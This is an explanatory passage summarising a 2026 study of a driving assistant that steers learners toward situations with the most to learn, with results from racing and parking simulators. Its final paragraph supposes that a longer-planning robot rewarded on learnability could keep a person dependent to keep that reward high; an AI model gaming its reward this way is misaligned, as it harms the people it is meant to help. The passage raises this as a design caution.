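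A robot can instead aim directly at something the person wants, such as being able to do the task alone. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built a driving assistant that steers learners towards situations where they have most to learn. It estimates how much from

learnability of a state = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The gap is small where the task is already easy and where the learner fails even with help. The assistant chooses actions by weighing learnability against task reward, and it gives less help where learnability is high. For example, a normal weight of 0.8 in the controls would drop to 0.2 in a state with a learnability of 0.75.

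Sixty people took part, 30 in a racing simulator and 30 in a parking simulator. In each group, ten practised with this assistant, ten with a standard assistant that blended its commands with theirs, and ten alone. Everyone then drove without help.

In racing, people who practised with the new assistant improved their lap times about five times as much as those with the standard one. People who practised alone improved even more, but had about twice as many collisions while practising. The new assistant was better than solo practice at making people drive smoothly and like an expert. Practising alone therefore worked best for the goal the drivers were given, which was to finish as fast as possible, while the new assistant worked best by the researchers' broader idea of good driving.

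In parking, the clearest gain was at a starting angle that people had not practised. They improved more than seven times as much there as people who had used the standard assistant. However, the standard assistant was safer during practice. Srivastava and colleagues tested everyone within the same hour, so the results don't show whether the skills lasted.

Learnability would also be a risky reward for a robot that plans across many sessions. It is highest when someone does well with help and badly without it, so the robot could keep it high by keeping the person dependent. The assistants in this study had little opportunity to do this because they planned only a short way ahead and used estimates fixed before anyone started. A robot that plans further ahead should be rewarded for how well the person performs alone, on a measure the person chose.
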